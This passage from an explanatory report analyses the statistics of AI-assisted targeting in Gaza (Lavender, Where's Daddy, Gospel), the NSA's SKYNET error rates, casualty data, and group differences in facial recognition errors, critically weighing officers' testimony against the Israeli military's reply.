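The last term is the share of fighters with those features whom the army already knows. If the army knows one fighter in ten, whatever their features, this term is 0.1 for everybody. Engineers can then divide each output by 0.1 to get the probability they want, though the ranking is correct even without this division.

Suppose that, of the 500 people who, like Idris, call many numbers and often change handsets, 100 are fighters and 400 are civilians. The right probability for each is then 20 per cent. If the army has files on 10 of the 100 fighters, the classifier's output is 10 out of 500, or 2 per cent. Dividing by 0.1, the share of fighters on file, gives the correct 20 per cent.

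But armies don't discover fighters at random. An army that finds them by intercepting calls is more likely to find those who use their phones a lot. Suppose that 50 of its 200 files are on fighters from this group. The output is then 50 out of 500, or 10 per cent, and dividing by 0.1 gives 100 per cent. The software would treat Idris as a certain fighter, although four out of five people like him are civilians. The army couldn't detect the mistake from its data, because it doesn't know which fighters are missing from its files.

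Human Rights Watch's conclusion that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" is too harsh as a description of positive-unlabelled learning in general. Statisticians use the method wherever confirmed negatives are hard to get, for example in medical records, which show who has a diagnosis but not who is healthy. It works if someone can justify an assumption about how the known cases were identified. In a war, that assumption is very hard to defend because the known cases come from earlier surveillance and suspicions.

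### Lavender, according to six officers

Abraham published his investigation in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister outlet, Local Call. He had interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and used AI to generate targets.

They said a change of policy created the demand for software. In earlier wars the army used the term "human target" for a senior commander whom it could lawfully kill at home, even with civilians nearby. Before approving such an attack, officers had to establish the man's rank, address and contact details, and when he was at home. This took a long time, but the list contained only a few dozen names. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, in which militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 240 hostages, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target. A senior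 officer whom Abraham calls B. said Israel did not know who the junior members were, because it had not routinely tracked them.

Lavender, which supplied the names, draws on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scores nearly everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people, or 1.6 per cent of the population, most of them as junior militants. The army approved the lists for general use about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff had checked a few hundred names by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. From then on, the officers said, they had to treat a mark from Lavender as an order.

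A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists objected to the examples used to train the system. The source said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers (rescuers and firefighters) in the training data. The source argued that even someone who thought these people deserved to die should worry about the effect on the rest of the population, because the system would go on to select others who communicated as civilians do.

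Suppose that 20 of the army's 200 files in Idris's town are on firefighters, from a brigade of 100. Then 20 per cent of the firefighters are on file as fighters, compared with 9 per cent of the real fighters (180 of 2,000). If the software can distinguish the brigade by its calls, it will rank all 100 firefighters above a typical fighter. A few wrong labels in a small group with distinctive habits can thus put the whole group near the top of the list.

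Human Rights Watch also worries about official definitions of terrorist groups. In the West Bank, the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups" and has detained people merely for belonging to such groups. If the training labels used similarly broad definitions, the classifier's errors would reflect them, but Human Rights Watch does not know whether the labels did.

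The officers also said the threshold changed. According to B., on days when too few people scored high enough to justify an attack, officers lowered the threshold because superiors kept shouting for more targets. The figure of 37,000 therefore depended on where officers set the threshold for a Hamas operative. When they set it low, the machine flagged civil defence workers and police officers. B. thought it a pity to waste bombs on such people, since they helped the Hamas government but did not endanger soldiers.

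Lowering the threshold in Idris's town from 80 to 70 tripled the number of civilians wrongly flagged while adding only 200 fighters. Officers in Gaza may have faced a similar trade-off, though nobody has published the numbers. B. described officers lowering the threshold because they had run out of names, which is a different reason from judging the missed fighters dangerous enough to justify more mistakes.

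Some mistakes did not depend on the threshold. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. B. thought most errors came from phones that a militant had given to his son, his older brother or some other man. One source asked how close to Hamas a person had to be to count as a member, and whether that included someone who helped without drawing a salary or who had left years ago. A score can't settle these questions, because they are about the definition of a member, which the engineers had already set when they chose the training examples.

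For junior targets, the officers said, the only required check was that the person was male. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so if the target was a woman, the machine had probably made a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and felt he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

This check can only catch mistakes about women. If 180 of the 980 civilians whom the software wrongly flags in Idris's town are women, an officer who applies it will remove all 180 and leave the other 800, including Idris. It also cannot catch the error that B. considered the most common, since a son or brother with a borrowed phone is also male. Age gave little protection, since one source said that fighters were normally over 17 but that this was not a condition. As in the count of military-age males in Pakistan, being male stood in for much of the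 evidence that someone was a fighter.

### Where's Daddy and Gospel

Once Lavender had marked someone, officers used other software to find him. They entered names into tracking programs, one of which, Where's Daddy, followed thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them came home. Human Rights Watch confirmed this kind of alert but could establish no further technical details. According to Abraham's sources, the first few thousand names entered were members of Hamas's special forces unit, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. Within weeks the list had grown to include everyone Lavender had marked. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

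The officers said the army preferred to attack these people at home because it was easier to find them there. For each junior militant it would accept the deaths of 15 or, according to another source, 20 civilians, and it used unguided bombs to save its more expensive ones. So if Lavender had marked the wrong man, the strike could also kill his family and neighbours. United Nations figures fit this account. In the first month, more than half of the dead, 6,120 people, belonged to 1,340 families, many of which died together at home. The figures don't show how many of those attacks began with Lavender.

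Other software estimated how many civilians were in a house. It took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half had gone, a house with ten residents counted as five people. But displaced families were moving into other people's houses, and one source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. The alert could also be out of date. In one case the target came home at eight in the evening and the air force bombed the house at three in the morning. By then he had left with his family, and two other families with children were in the building.

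For junior targets, the army saved time by dropping its usual post-attack assessment, the one stage at which the officers might have learned that Lavender had been wrong. They said they often didn't know whether the target himself had died, let alone how many others.

Gospel marks buildings and other structures rather than people. It can propose dozens in a day, according to Common Dreams. Human Rights Watch, drawing on press reports, says its targets include military ones such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. The military described a tool of this kind on its website in 2020 and named Gospel there in 2023. Human Rights Watch thinks Gospel probably also uses positive-unlabelled learning, but has less information about it than about Lavender. Gospel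 can list a family home because a resident has been marked as a militant, so if that marking is wrong, the home is wrongly listed too.

### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF rejected the central claim in its reply to the Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts from +972. It said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or one that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said the "system" was "simply a database" that gave analysts current information on the military operatives of terrorist organisations. The table compares the main claims with this reply.

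| Claim | What it rests on | The IDF's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Software scores people by their resemblance to known militants | An officer's lecture in 2023 and the six officers | Denies using AI to identify operatives or predict who is one |
| The scoring uses positive-unlabelled learning | Human Rights Watch's inference from the lecture | Not addressed |
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | The officers | Not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
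| The training data included civil defence and ministry staff | One source who worked with the data scientists | Not addressed |
| Officers lowered the threshold when targets ran short | One senior officer | Not addressed |
| For junior targets, officers checked only that the person was male | The officers | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| The army accepted a fixed number of civilian deaths per junior target | The officers | Commanders assess each strike individually |
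| Software signals when a marked person enters a place | Human Rights Watch confirmed the function; its use on homes rests on the officers | Rejects any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes |

Some of these disagreements may be smaller than they look. The IDF described its directives and the officers described what they did, so the two accounts could both be true if staff didn't follow the directives. But the officers also said that the order to accept Lavender's lists came from above, which would mean that the practice had official approval.

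The IDF's denial that any AI system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which a serving officer publicly described a tool for that purpose. The denial could still be true if the military had stopped using the tool, or if it regards a score as one more piece of intelligence and not as a prediction. The IDF also did not explain how a person comes to be in its database of information on "military operatives", although someone or something must first decide who they are.

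The number of news reports on Lavender makes the testimony look better supported than it is. As The Conversation noted, the Guardian's article was based on the same sources as +972's. In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA*, whose title is the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage, added more witnesses. It draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The addition is considerable, but Abraham made the film with Rachel Szor, so it is not an independent check on his earlier work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reported that Israel condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* responded to the film with an interview on how the IDF uses AI to assess and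 reduce collateral damage.

The officers' testimony has some strengths. Several details reflect badly on the officers themselves, such as B.'s admission to approving people after 20 seconds. Not all of them opposed the system, and the lecture and the confirmed tracking tool support parts of what they said. But anonymous officers can exaggerate or generalise from their own unit, and the claims about thresholds and training data each depend on a single person.

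### The case for the statistical approach

B. defended Lavender despite these flaws. Everyone in the operations room had lost someone on 7 October, and B. trusted a statistical mechanism far more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer thought it pointless to spend an analyst's time on a junior militant, because in a war there was no time to investigate every target and the army had to accept some errors.

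Neustein (2026) argues in an opinion article, *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, that without software the Israeli army would have had to give up on individual targets and flatten whole areas. Israel was fighting on several fronts with over 240 hostages in Gaza, and its allies were pressing it to finish quickly. She argues that analysts could not have cross-checked enough phone logs, video and facial recognition data to produce tens of thousands of targets within weeks. She adds that human judgement is also prejudiced, citing racial profiling by American police.

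Human analysts can be prejudiced too, and a comparison of Lavender with the analysts it replaced would be valuable, but nobody has published one. Lavender was trained on human decisions about who counted as a Hamas operative, however, so it could inherit the prejudices of the people who made them.

The argument about time is weaker. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 approvals take about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. At an hour each, they would take 37,000 hours, which 200 analysts working 45 hours a week could finish in about four weeks. An hour is much less than the old procedure required, but it would allow an analyst to find out who was using a phone. Neustein also assumes that the army had to choose between a list of tens of thousands and indiscriminate bombing. The officers said the army had fought earlier wars without attacking junior militants in their homes, and that it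 stopped attacking them there on a large scale later in this one. They attributed the change to American pressure, a shortage of bombs and the destruction of most of the houses.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, blames the demand for targets more than the software's mistakes. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war, at which the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported 1,500 strikes. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. This figure covers targets of every kind, so it doesn't measure Lavender's contribution, and it falls far short of establishing Ben Daniel's charge that the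 war was a genocide. But the exchange fits B.'s account of superiors shouting for more names. Officers could lower Lavender's threshold whenever they ran short, which removed the limit that the old approval procedure had put on how many people the army could attack.

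## What an error rate does and does not say

The error rates reported for SKYNET and Lavender cannot be compared directly because they are shares of different groups. NSA analysts reported that SKYNET, in the better of two tests, raised false alarms for 0.008 per cent of innocent phones while missing half of the couriers. Abraham's sources said that about 10 per cent of the people Lavender flagged were mistakes. In Idris's town, the same 980 mistakes came to 1 per cent of innocent people and 38 per cent of flagged people.

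### SKYNET's false alarms

The courier team's "false alarm rate" is the civilian false positive rate, counted in phones. It changes with the threshold, so it means little without the share of couriers missed. The analysts set the threshold where the software missed half of the known couriers, then counted how many of 100,000 other selectors scored above it. With only the known couriers as examples, 0.18 per cent did. After they added phone numbers from intelligence reports, the rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

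Among the 55 million selectors that the NSA scored, a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent would produce 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008 per cent would produce 4,400. The share of flagged phones that really belonged to couriers also depends on how many couriers there were, which is not public. If there were 2,000, a threshold that missed half of them would find 1,000. At the higher false alarm rate, 1 per cent of the 100,000 flagged phones would belong to couriers. At the lower rate, 18.5 per cent of the 5,400 flagged phones would belong to couriers, even though the classifier would correctly pass over 99.992 per cent of innocent phones.

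The guess of 2,000 matters a great deal:

| Couriers among the 55 million selectors | Flags that are right at a 0.18% false alarm rate | Flags that are right at a 0.008% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 18.5% |
| 20,000 | 9% | 69% |

The software is identical in every row of the table, and only the base rate changes. The security expert Bruce Schneier made the same point with a hypothetical system that searches a trillion emails, calls and purchases a year for signs of ten terrorist plots. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent events, the police get a billion false alarms for every real plot. If it wrongly flags one in a million, they still get about 2,750 false alarms a day.

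However, an agency looking for leads can start at the top of the ranking, where mistakes should be rarer, instead of following up everyone above a fixed threshold. The courier team checked the top 100 selectors and found that the NSA was already watching six of them, 46 times as many as a random draw would give. But that only shows agreement with earlier suspicions, and nobody has published what the other 94 turned out to be.

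Some press reports mixed up the two false alarm rates. SiliconANGLE's *SKYNET, an AI system built by the NSA to locate terrorists* (2016) gave the rate as 0.008 per cent but wrote that up to 99,000 people might have been mislabelled. That number comes from the 0.18 per cent rate, as Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* explained. Both articles also treated the 55 million selectors as people. The 99,000 figure, and the 4,400 that the 0.008 per cent rate gives, are projections from a test. There is no public evidence that the NSA ever drew up a list of 99,000 or 4,400 suspects.

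### A test with seven couriers

Even as projections, the numbers are shaky because the analysts tested only seven known couriers. Half of seven is not a whole number, so the threshold presumably caught three or four. If it caught four, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all couriers it would catch runs from 18 to 90 per cent. That interval assumes the seven were a random draw from all couriers, but they were couriers the NSA had managed to find, who may well have been easier to find than the rest.

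The false alarm rate has the same weakness. It depends on the threshold, which depends on the score of whichever courier ranked in the middle of the seven. If that man had travelled less, the analysts would have had to lower the threshold to catch him and would have flagged more innocent phones. The lower rate is also based on only about eight phones out of 100,000.

The analysts' own figures are unstable in this way. Besides the false alarm rate, they calculated a mean reciprocal rank, which measures how close to the top of the ranking the hidden couriers came. It is the average of the couriers' scores, where first place scores 1 and tenth place scores 1/10. When the analysts added the extra training examples, the false alarm rate improved more than twentyfold, but the mean reciprocal rank worsened from about 1/10 to 1/14. With so few couriers, a change in the position of one or two can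 make one measure much better and another worse. The summary slide pairs the improved false alarm rate with the older, better mean reciprocal rank.

Lawyers who use software to search large sets of documents have the same problem. ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work, warns that the standard sample of 383 documents is of little use for estimating precision when only 1 to 3 per cent of the documents are relevant. Such a sample would contain four to eleven relevant documents, which is similar to the seven couriers in SKYNET's test.

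Nextgov quotes the statistician Patrick Ball as saying that the NSA's assessment of the programme was worthless if it had used the same records for training and testing. It had not done so for the couriers, because the analysts held out each pair while training on the other six. For the innocent phones, the analysts trained the software on 100,000 random selectors and measured false alarms on 100,000, but they don't state in the slides whether these were the same ones. If they were, the software had already learned to treat those phones as innocent, and the false alarm rate on all the others would be higher, perhaps much higher.

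### Lavender's 10 per cent

The error figure for Lavender comes from the army's hand check of several hundred marked people, whom intelligence staff picked at random. It is therefore a false discovery rate, the share of marked people who were marked by mistake, and using it doesn't require an estimate of how many militants are in Gaza. Applied to the 37,000 people Lavender had marked at its peak, it implies about 3,700 mistakes.

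If 3,700 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were wrongly marked, the false positive rate would be about 0.16 per cent, close to SKYNET's original 0.18 per cent. Yet 10 per cent of the flags would be wrong in Gaza, compared with 99 per cent in the example with 2,000 couriers, because militants were a much larger share of Gaza's population than couriers were of Pakistan's phone users.

The 10 per cent is itself an estimate from a sample. If the staff checked 400 people, the margin of error is

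1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 percentage points either way. The true share could then plausibly lie anywhere between 7 and 13 per cent, which is about 2,600 to 4,800 people out of 37,000. With 200 people checked, the margin would be about 4 points. The army has not published the size of the sample.

This margin covers only chance in which cases were sampled, not mistakes by the staff who checked them. If the staff looked at the same calls and contacts that the software had scored, they would have tended to agree with it, much as SKYNET seemed to confirm what the NSA already believed about Zaidan. Abraham's article doesn't describe what evidence they used.

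The margin also doesn't cover a change of threshold. When officers in Idris's town lower theirs from 80 to 70, they add 200 fighters and 1,960 civilians to the list, so 91 per cent of the new names are wrong. A check at 80 would not reveal this. According to B., officers also lowered Lavender's threshold when they ran out of targets. If staff drew their sample from a list of 20,000 names, and officers later added 17,000 lower-scoring people, 40 per cent of them civilians, Lavender's mistakes would number 8,800 instead of the 3,700 expected from a 10 per cent error rate. These numbers are invented, but if the scores are informative, people with lower scores are less likely to be fighters, so lowering the threshold raises the error rate.

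The rate can also change over time even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose half of the 2,000 fighters in Idris's town die or stop using phones. The software flags 800 of the remaining 1,000 but still flags 980 civilians, so the false discovery rate rises from 38 to 55 per cent. Civilians can also start to behave more like fighters. Yossi Sariel's book on target machines listed frequent changes of phone and address as suspicious signs, and one of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. In the first week of the war, Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, so many of them also had a new address.

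An army could have caught such changes by repeating the check every few weeks. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication that the Israeli military had a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Sylvia (2025) lists the lack of assessments after operations among the main concerns about Israel's systems.

The share of wrong people among those attacked depends on how carefully people check the names the system produces. Defenders of the system could therefore argue that a 10 per cent error rate at this stage is harmless if checks follow. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, cited in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), describe the use of Lavender and Gospel as only a "very preliminary" part of the process. Careful checks would bring the share below 10 per cent, but if officers only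 checked that a junior target was male, as Abraham's sources said, it would hardly fall.

### Wrong person, wrong category, wrong place

Even if the 10 per cent error rate were exactly right, it would not cover many of the ways a strike can go wrong, because the hand check tested only whether a marked person was affiliated with Hamas.

Idris, who calls fighters only because he repairs their phones, is misidentified as a fighter. Most people think of this kind of error when they hear that a system is 90 per cent accurate.

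Putting someone in the wrong category is a different error, because the software can have the facts right. A clerk in the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry does work for Hamas, so a check for affiliation would count him as a correct identification. Under the ICRC's test, however, he is a civilian unless he also takes part in the fighting. Abraham describes the 10 per cent as people who were not in Hamas's military wing at all, which would mean the check was stricter than one for affiliation. But if the checkers used the term "Hamas operative" as loosely as the team that trained Lavender reportedly did, the 90 per cent may include many police officers and civil defence workers.

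In the third case the software is right about the man and his status, but the army attacks someone else. The target's brother may now have his phone, or the target may have left the house before the bomb fell. Abraham's sources described several strikes in which the target was not at home.

These errors compound. Suppose an army flags 1,000 people and attacks each of them at home, with the following invented error rates:

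| Error | Invented rate | Strikes still on course |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person: no real link to the armed group | 10% of 1,000 | 900 |
| Wrong category: linked to the group, but a protected civilian | 15% of 900 | 765 |
| Wrong place or phone: a lawful target, but somewhere else | 20% of 765 | 612 |

The army could truthfully say that its software identifies the right people 90 per cent of the time, even though only 61 per cent of its strikes kill a lawful target. A real chain could do better, for instance if an analyst at the last stage checked who lived in the house, found a phone repairer and cancelled the attack. It could also do worse, for instance if commanders were in a hurry and attacked on old locations.

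### Do people make more mistakes?

The IDF says its tools make analysts' work more precise and reduce the risk of errors. This is plausible, and RUSI agrees that in theory machine learning could help analysts make far more accurate decisions. Human judgement in this war has a poor record, at least where reporters have been able to check it. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* (August 2025) describes a battalion in Rafah that killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, although an officer in the battalion testified that all but two had been unarmed. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz looked into 200 supposed terrorists whom one division had killed, and could verify only ten as Hamas operatives.

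The fair comparison for Lavender's 10 per cent error rate is with the analysts who used to build each target file by hand, but nobody has published their error rate. Lavender's rate looks excellent next to the numbers above, but those depend on labels that soldiers on the ground gave to people they had already killed, while Lavender marked people in advance. The soldiers often had a reason to justify the shooting. Being unarmed or unverified also doesn't prove that someone was a civilian.

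The number of people misidentified depends on the length of the target list as well as the error rate. The old list contained a few dozen senior commanders. If analysts had got half of 50 names wrong, they would have misidentified 25 people, compared with some 3,700 for Lavender at a 10 per cent error rate. Software more accurate than any analyst might be an improvement, but not if the army uses it to attack hundreds of times as many people.

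An experiment could test whether the software is more accurate than the analysts. Researchers would draw a random sample of residents, including people the software had not flagged, because a sample of only flagged people can't show how many fighters the software missed. One team of analysts would judge the sample without the software, the software alone would score the same people, and a second team would judge them with the software's help. The researchers would then compare all three sets of answers with evidence that none of them had used, and count wrongly flagged civilians and missed fighters separately. They would need a much larger sample to find out whether the errors fell more heavily on one group of civilians. Each team should also have only as much time as it would get in a war, because analysts may make different errors in 20 seconds than in an afternoon.

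The Israeli military may already hold most of the evidence for a rougher version. According to +972 Magazine, its intelligence directorate keeps a list of 47,653 people it considers active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Sources said the list came from the groups' own internal documents, which the reporters could not verify. The army could compare this list with the 37,000 people Lavender marked. The two totals are similar, but the overlap between the lists could be large or small. The comparison would have flaws, since membership records can be out of date and the army may since have used the documents to update Lavender. It would still be much better evidence than a single hand check from October 2023.

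### What casualty totals can show

The same database records which of these people the army believes it has killed. +972 Magazine, its sister outlet Local Call and the Guardian obtained the figures for May 2025, when Gaza's health ministry counted about 53,000 dead. The army considered 7,330 people on the list certainly dead and another 1,570 probably dead, 8,900 in all. If everyone else who died was a civilian, civilians made up 83 per cent of the dead, or 86 per cent if only those listed as certainly dead are counted as fighters.

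Both percentages depend on assumptions. The database omits fighters whom the army killed but could not name, and people who fought without belonging to either group, so the true civilian share could be lower. The health ministry's count probably also misses many deaths, which could raise the share. Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials put their losses at about 6,500 in December 2024, close to the database's figure. The Israeli military did not dispute the figures at first, but three weeks later it told the Guardian that they were incorrect, without giving others.

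The Israeli military's public claims are much higher. Shortly before the ceasefire of October 2025, it said it had killed at least 22,000 fighters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s estimate of 70,000 Palestinians killed during war* (2026). The newspaper compared this with a total of 71,667 deaths and concluded that more than three civilians had died for every militant. But these figures give 3.3 total deaths per militant and 2.3 civilian deaths per militant, which means civilians were 69 per cent of the dead. Mistakes of this kind are common in this subject. Israeli media reported in January 2026 that the military had accepted a death toll of about 70,000, according to Reuters (2026). The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* quoted a military spokesman's reply that such reports "do not reflect official data".

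The 83 per cent figure is not Lavender's error rate, because most of the people who die in an air strike were never on anyone's list. In the chain above, suppose that each of the 1,000 strikes also kills ten people who happen to be in the building, a number one of Abraham's officers used as an example. The target is at home in 800 cases, and in 612 of them he is a lawful target. The strikes kill 10,800 people, of whom 94 per cent are civilians. If the software and the officers always picked the right person and category, and the only remaining errors were about where the target was, the strikes would kill 800 lawful targets among the same 10,800 dead. Civilians would still be 93 per cent of the dead. A flawless classifier would barely change the civilian share, which depends mostly on where the army attacks people and how many bystanders it is willing to kill.

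The civilian share of deaths also varies greatly with how the war is fought. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reported data from ACLED, a group that tracks armed conflicts, for the offensive that began in March 2025. For the nine months after the ceasefire, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* (2026) concluded that at least half of the dead were probably fighters. Its count of about 420 fighters is closer to two-fifths of the nearly 1,000 deaths in AP's *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000, officials say* (2026). By either estimate, the civilian share had fallen by a third or more in less than a year, and nobody has attributed the drop to better software.

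Timing is a further obstacle. Abraham's sources said the mass bombing of junior militants at home happened early in the war, and one of them thought it had lasted only a week or two. About 15,000 of the 53,000 deaths occurred in the first six weeks. No one claims that Lavender played a part in all of those, and more than 70 per cent of the total came later.

The database is more informative about the army's own counting. In late 2024, Southern Command, which ran the war in Gaza, estimated without a list of names that it had killed around 17,000 militants. Months later, the count by name had reached only 8,900. A security source explained that the army had at first relied on commanders' reports of how many terrorists they had killed. Fighters whom nobody could identify may account for part of the gap, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

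The database gives at most a rough upper limit on how many of the militants Lavender marked had died. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 marked people were militants and the army's list includes them, no more than about a quarter of those militants were known or believed to be dead by May 2025. It is impossible to tell how many of the other 3,700 died. A man like Idris would not be on a list of members, so his death would appear only in the health ministry's total, along with those of his sister and their neighbours.

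## Facial recognition: error rates that differ by group

Nobody has published error rates for Lavender or SKYNET broken down by group. Such figures exist for facial recognition because standards laboratories have tested the software on large numbers of people whose identity, sex, and ethnicity or country of birth they knew. Most of these people were travellers or volunteers, so the results don't transfer directly to a war. But they are good evidence that a program using the same threshold for everyone can make many times more mistakes about some groups than about others.

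### From a face to a score

Face-matching software finds a face in a photograph, adjusts it to a standard position and uses a neural network to turn it into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network so that photos of the same person produce more similar templates than photos of different people. The software then computes a similarity score for two templates and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. Each developer chooses its own scale for the score, which is not a probability, so a threshold of 0.8 may be strict in one product and loose in another.

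A border gate that checks a traveller against her passport photo makes a single comparison, which is called one-to-one verification. In a one-to-many search, a camera checks a passer-by against everyone on a list, and each comparison is another chance of a mistake. If two different people match with probability *f* and the list holds *N* people, the chance that someone who is not on the list matches at least one person who is on it is

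1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *f* while that product is small.

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on the tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and software that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so 10,000 visitors a day produce five false alarms. With 5,000 names on the list, there would be about 50. Raising the match threshold would reduce false alarms, but the casino would miss more cheats. Some developers adjust the scores to keep false alarms roughly constant as the list grows, so this calculation does not apply to their products.

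Police investigators often use no threshold. Their software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as 50, however weak the resemblance. If the person in the photo is not in the database, all 50 are wrong, and a human has to reject every one.

### What NIST has measured

Much of the concern about unequal errors goes back to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial programs that classify a face as male or female, and found that the programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The programs did not identify people, so the study could not measure how often facial recognition confuses one person with another. The study helped prompt NIST to measure that, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

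NIST published its first large report on the subject in December 2019. It tested 189 algorithms on 18 million images of 8 million people, and according to its announcement, most had different error rates for different groups. False matches were more common among women, East Asians, Africans, the old and the very young, but some Chinese algorithms had low false match rates on Chinese faces. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* emphasised NIST's finding that the most accurate algorithms had "undetectable" differences between groups.

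NIST still tests new algorithms and publishes the results. For its current one-to-many test, described in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), it built a list of about 350,000 adults from border-crossing photos and searched it with 858,000 visa-style photos, some of people on the list and some of people not on it. It has no data on ethnicity, so it uses country of birth and compares men and women from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. For each algorithm, it sets the threshold so that 0.2 per cent of searches for unlisted Eastern European women produce a false match, then applies that threshold to everyone.

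NIST's guide to the results highlights a false match rate for East Asian women about 200 times that for Eastern European women, with roughly 40 per cent of searches producing a false match. It also highlights a rate for West African women 19 times that for Eastern European women and, at the other extreme, a result in which no group's rate was more than three times that for Eastern European women.

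Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the list holds about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women. This gives an unlisted East Asian woman more chances to match someone who resembles her. After adjusting for list size, each comparison is still about 60 times as likely to produce a false match. The list includes only about 11,000 West African women, so the 19-fold gap for them understates the difference per comparison, which is closer to 50-fold.

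The gaps are smaller but still considerable for men of fighting age, who matter most for military use. Grother reported results for one 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics that compared high-quality photos of men aged 20 to 35. The same threshold was used for everyone and gave an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000.

| Both men born in | False matches per comparison | Compared with Poland |
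|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 1 |
| Iran | 1 in 10,700 | 2 times |
| Iraq | 1 in 6,000 | 4 times |
| Pakistan | 1 in 5,200 | 5 times |
| India | 1 in 3,700 | 6 times |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 15 times |

The same algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. Other algorithms have different error patterns.

### The British police database

British police forces search a shared intelligence system, the Police National Database, for faces that resemble a suspect's photo. The government commissioned a test of the database's Cognitec facial recognition software and published the results in December 2025 as the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*.

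The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used photos it had collected in 2022 for an earlier police test. They showed 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, and included custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures and selfies. The laboratory searched for these photos in a set of about 180,000 real custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The set included the volunteer's own portrait in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

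With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The differences between groups appeared in the searches for people who were not on the list. The table shows the share of those searches that produced a false match. Its last row shows the share of listed people the software found.

| Threshold | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
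| Asian | 0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Listed people found | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people. That ratio is unreliable because the white rate has a standard error as large as the rate itself and may reflect a single false match. The gap is still far too large to be due to chance. At a threshold of 0.7, the ratio falls to about four, but the absolute gap grows to 39 percentage points.

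At a setting of 0.9 the software made no false matches, but the groups now differed in how often it missed people on the list. It found 98 per cent of the listed Asian volunteers, 91 per cent of the white ones and 87 per cent of the Black ones.

The test list of 180,000 is also much shorter than the database itself, which holds more than 19 million custody photos. If false matches grew with the list as in the formula, the overall rate of 0.2 per cent at a threshold of 0.85 would become about 19 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because the real database has a different mix of people and the software may adjust for list length. But a threshold that looked safe in the test could produce many more false matches in use.

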